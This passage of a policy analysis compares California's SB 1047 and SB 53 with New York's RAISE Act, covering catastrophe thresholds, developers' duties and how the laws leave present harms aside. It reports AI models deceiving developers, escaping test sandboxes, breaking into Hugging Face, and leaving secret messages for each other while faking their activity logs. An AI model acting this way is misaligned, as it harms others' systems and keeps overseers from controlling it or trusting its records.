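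The working group took no position on any bill, but Wiener used its recommendations to write SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. New York followed with the RAISE Act. Both laws deal with catastrophic harm and leave present harms to other legislation.

### What counted as evidence

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, had praised work on "demonstrable risks". A critic could take his call for empirical evidence to mean that a danger must already have hurt someone. The working group took a broader view, writing that evidence-based policy is "not limited to data and observations of realized harms" and also includes prediction, modeling, adversarial testing and comparisons with history. For example, people can know that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode.

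The group drew its historical comparisons from the internet, tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a program meant to count the machines connected to the internet. It spread out of his control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. Researchers had warned about weak security for years, but policymakers had responded to one incident at a time, and by the time the internet became commercial the flaws were very hard to remove. In the fossil fuel case, ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company told the public that such forecasts were speculative.

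These cases show that people can sometimes foresee a harm well before it happens. They are weaker evidence that people can foresee harm from AI, because the warnings proved right in all three cases, and a fair test would also include false alarms, such as the fears about GPT-2. The nuclear and climate predictions also rested on well-tested physics, while the working group itself called the scientific foundations of modern AI immature.

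The group sorted AI's risks by the strength of the evidence, following the first *International AI Safety Report*. It found established evidence of harm from scams, sexual deepfakes, biased or unreliable output, and privacy violations. The evidence was growing but unclear for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks, loss of control, and large-scale effects on jobs. By this standard, the evidence for mass job losses, one of the harms on Lofgren's list, was no firmer than that for AI-enabled hacking.

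### What had changed since the veto

The working group described several developments in the nine months after the veto:

- Developers had improved their models by letting them use more computing power while answering a question, as well as during training. DeepSeek's R1 also showed that a given level of performance now took less computing power to build.
- AI agents had advanced from narrow assistants to systems that could complete tasks of several steps, such as booking a reservation, with little supervision.
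- Developers' own tests showed more dangerous abilities. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off an early warning for help with cyberattacks.
- Models had sometimes deceived their developers, exploited loopholes in their goals, or recognized that they were being tested. The group called these effects "currently benign" but thought they might foreshadow harm.

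This is close to the "empirical trajectory analysis" that Newsom had said SB 1047 lacked. Much of it came from the companies, though, and some has held up better than the rest. The trial with 153 beginners found that the models of that summer gave them no significant help with core laboratory tasks. The warnings about hacking and loss of control look much better supported after the break-ins of 2026.

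The group recommended rules that would produce more evidence through published safety information, whistleblower protections, outside evaluation and incident reports, but it did not say how much evidence a law needs.

### What the working group left out

The group said it did not cover AI's effects on work, the environmental impact of data centers, or the full range of ways to misuse AI because it understood Newsom to have asked about frontier models. The inquiry therefore excluded two of Lofgren's five neglected harms, jobs and the environment.

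The group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses. Some respondents asked for rules based on how people use AI, and some wanted more on the future of work. These requests repeated parts of the use claim and the priority claim, but the group classified them as outside its scope.

Its advice on thresholds could still have helped address present harms. It suggested that lawmakers choose a threshold to fit the law's purpose, and noted that one based on impact could account for a model's use in hiring, housing or criminal justice. SB 53 instead based its threshold on computing power and revenue.

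### How the new laws define catastrophe

The text of SB 53, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of three things:

1. Give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
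2. Carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight".
3. Evade the control of its developer or user.

New York adopted the same definition by amending its RAISE Act. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and the amendment in March 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment replaced New York's term, "critical harm", with California's "catastrophic risk". The table shows how the thresholds changed, with figures for the earlier versions taken from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection and from Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption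 Debate* (2025).

| Law | Casualties | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties", with no number | $500 million, in two of the four categories |
| SB 53, earlier version | More than 100 | $1 billion |
| SB 53 as signed | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act before the amendment | 100 or more | $1 billion |
| RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |

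SB 53 set a specific casualty threshold, which SB 1047 had left to the courts to determine. The threshold is fairly low, since a bad train crash can kill or seriously injure 50 people.

But SB 53 covers fewer ways of causing a disaster. In the earlier example, hackers use a model's precise instructions to disable substations and do $2 billion of damage. SB 1047 would have covered this attack, but SB 53 probably doesn't, because people carried it out and the model only provided instructions. If an AI agent attacked the same substations without supervision, SB 53 would cover the attack. The new law also dropped SB 1047's category of other, equally grave harms.

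### Which duties survived

The next table compares the main duties on the largest developers.

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | Write, follow and publish it, and take reasonable care | Write, follow and publish it |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published summary of the risk assessment |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required, but the developer must disclose how far outsiders took part |
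| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Fines for breaking safety duties | Up to 10 percent of computing costs for a first violation, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no harm required |

Nearly all the remaining provisions regulate process. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk but sets no limit on that risk, so even a weak plan could satisfy the law. The law resembles Anthropic's 2024 proposal but lacks the liability that the proposal included to punish poor plans.

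SB 53 is stricter than the bill Newsom vetoed in one respect, because the attorney general can fine a large developer for failing to publish or follow its plan before anyone is hurt. But the maximum fine is $1 million, only about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest companies with full duties, which apply above $500 million a year. Frontier model developers with less revenue have lighter duties, such as publishing basic facts about each model and reporting incidents.

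New York's RAISE Act places much the same duties on developers as California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The main differences are in oversight. New York is creating a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services that can write its own rules, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The act as signed in December gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's comparison.

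### Do these laws reach present harms?

The later laws on catastrophic risk hardly cover present harms. A résumé-ranking system that penalizes women and an image generator that makes a fake nude picture of someone both fall outside the three kinds of conduct listed in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Fraud comes closest, because the definition includes theft by false pretenses, but the model would have to run the scam without meaningful supervision and cause more than $1 billion in losses in a single incident.

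SB 53's narrow scope extends to provisions that could easily have addressed both kinds of harm, such as its new whistleblower protections. These cover employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and they apply to reports of catastrophic danger or violations of the act. They may protect an engineer who discovers that a chatbot gives useful advice on nerve agents, but one who discovers that a hiring tool discriminates has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

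SB 53 does not block laws on present harms, either. It overrides city and county rules only if they specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It would not prevent a city from regulating landlords' screening software, for example.

### Why did Newsom sign this one?

Like SB 1047, SB 53 covers models based on computing power, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, regardless of whether people use them in high-risk settings. Newsom had objected to both features in his veto message for SB 1047, but he signed SB 53.

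Stronger evidence may be part of the explanation. In SB 53's findings, the legislature cited the working group's report, along with advances in AI that "could pose potential catastrophic risk". Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 amendments also drew on the group's recommendations, according to his announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Rejecting advice he had commissioned would have been awkward for Newsom, especially since a prominent critic of the first bill helped lead the group.

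The lighter duties probably mattered more than the new evidence. If the evidence had been the main reason, the bill would probably have become stricter as the evidence grew, but it became milder. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the milder terms to lobbying by the technology industry. Large developers also had less to lose because, according to Senator Wiener's office, the bill wrote into law commitments they had already made. The crude threshold mattered less once it could no longer block a release.

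The objection about present harms had little visible influence on these later laws. Responses to the working group's draft had raised it, but SB 53's final text did not address it. By 2026, opponents of new safety rules were making other arguments. When Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing that September, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, complained that a separate Californian regime would fragment the market, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

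### The first test

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. That summer, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and the law did not require OpenAI to report it. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gave two reasons why SB 53 did not cover the escape. The law requires reports of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running.

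The second reason is less certain than the first. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law exempts only deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. According to Mission Local, the outside researchers who investigated found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. A court might therefore decide that the exemption did not apply, but the state would still have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

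Legislators had deliberately narrowed the reporting requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the final amendments to SB 53 limited some categories of incident to those "that actually result in harm". This was a reasonable response to the working group's warning that an office flooded with minor reports might miss the serious ones. But the limit excludes near misses in those categories, which defeats much of the purpose of a law meant to produce evidence before a disaster. Near misses are most useful to regulators because they reveal dangers before anyone has died.

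Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and its broader definition of a safety incident makes this plausible. Either way, the state would have received a report only after the attack, too late to prevent it.

It is too early to judge enforcement. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state's first summaries of incident and whistleblower reports are due from January 1, 2027, so the public can't yet tell how many reports there have been. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that the state would have to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Hugging Face case fits that prediction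 fairly well, since the public learned of the attack from the two companies.

Bauer-Kahan had also written AB 2930, the anti-discrimination bill, so at least one leading legislator was working on both kinds of harm.

### Who changed their minds?

In September 2026 Wiener told Mission Local that events had proved the bill's supporters right and its critics wrong. He is right about critics who had called AI attacks science fiction, but AI has not yet caused mass casualties, so those who doubted that it would have not been proven wrong. Wiener was running for Congress at the time, with financial support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

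Wiener has been more moderate about his own law, SB 53. In February he said it would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). After the Hugging Face attack he told KQED that he still considered it strong but did not think the work was finished. In early September he joined legislators from New York and Illinois in urging AI companies to agree on a safety pact. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them calling the models' behavior "a warning shot to us all".

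Lofgren and Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna said that Washington should regulate AI, and proposed a federal institute to oversee reinforcement learning, the training method he blamed for the attack. In 2024 he and seven colleagues had written of hypothetical risks. By 2026 he no longer disputed that the danger justified government action, but he wanted the federal government to control how companies train their models, a more intrusive rule than anything in SB 53.

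Newsom changed course most clearly. On September 18, 2026, he ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, and LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The resulting recommendations appeared two months later in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They include:

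- safety standards set by the state instead of by each company
- mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment
- wider reporting of safety incidents
- power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- power to limit the use of AI that designs its own successors without human input.

Several of these proposals go further than SB 1047, which let developers write their own protocols and did not restrict AI research by AI. The last proposal is also anticipatory, because AI that designs its successors has not yet caused a catastrophe. Newsom's office justified the plan partly by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped their test environments. His 2024 standard thus turned out to allow strong rules after near misses, before any disaster.

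These are recommendations, and most would need new legislation. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would have to carry them out. Bonta and a state senator have already introduced a bill to slow the development of AI (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

### Separate laws or one?

California's AI laws are separate statutes, though Newsom's office presents them as a single framework that covers frontier models, deepfakes, privacy, children and workers. AB 1405, one of the auditing laws Newsom signed in September, could link them. The law, which Bauer-Kahan wrote, sets up a state registry for people who audit AI systems for compliance with California law. It is not limited to catastrophic risk, so it could cover both an auditor who tests hiring software for bias and one who checks a frontier developer's safety plan. The registry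 need not open until 2029.

Other states have copied the separation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53's approach as a way to gather evidence for later laws, but concede that California needs to ensure that serious incidents are reported. Some of them had worked on the California report, so they were partly judging their own advice.

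The main proposals for national rules also keep the two kinds of harm apart. Wiener suggested making SB 53 the national model. Khanna's proposed institute would supervise a training method. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, Xinhua reported. Capability-based rules suit a model that can hack a power company, but they do little for a rejected tenant, because screening software can discriminate without advanced capabilities.

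Separate laws help people concerned with present harms, because a fight over frontier models need not delay a bill on housing. A national law could still hurt them if Congress used it to override state AI laws in general. President Trump has already discouraged state regulation by executive order. If Congress adopted SB 53's duties and canceled the states' other AI laws in exchange, a worker in California could lose her protection against being fired by software and get nothing in its place. The clause overriding state law, rather than the rules on catastrophe, would then have crowded out protection against present harms.
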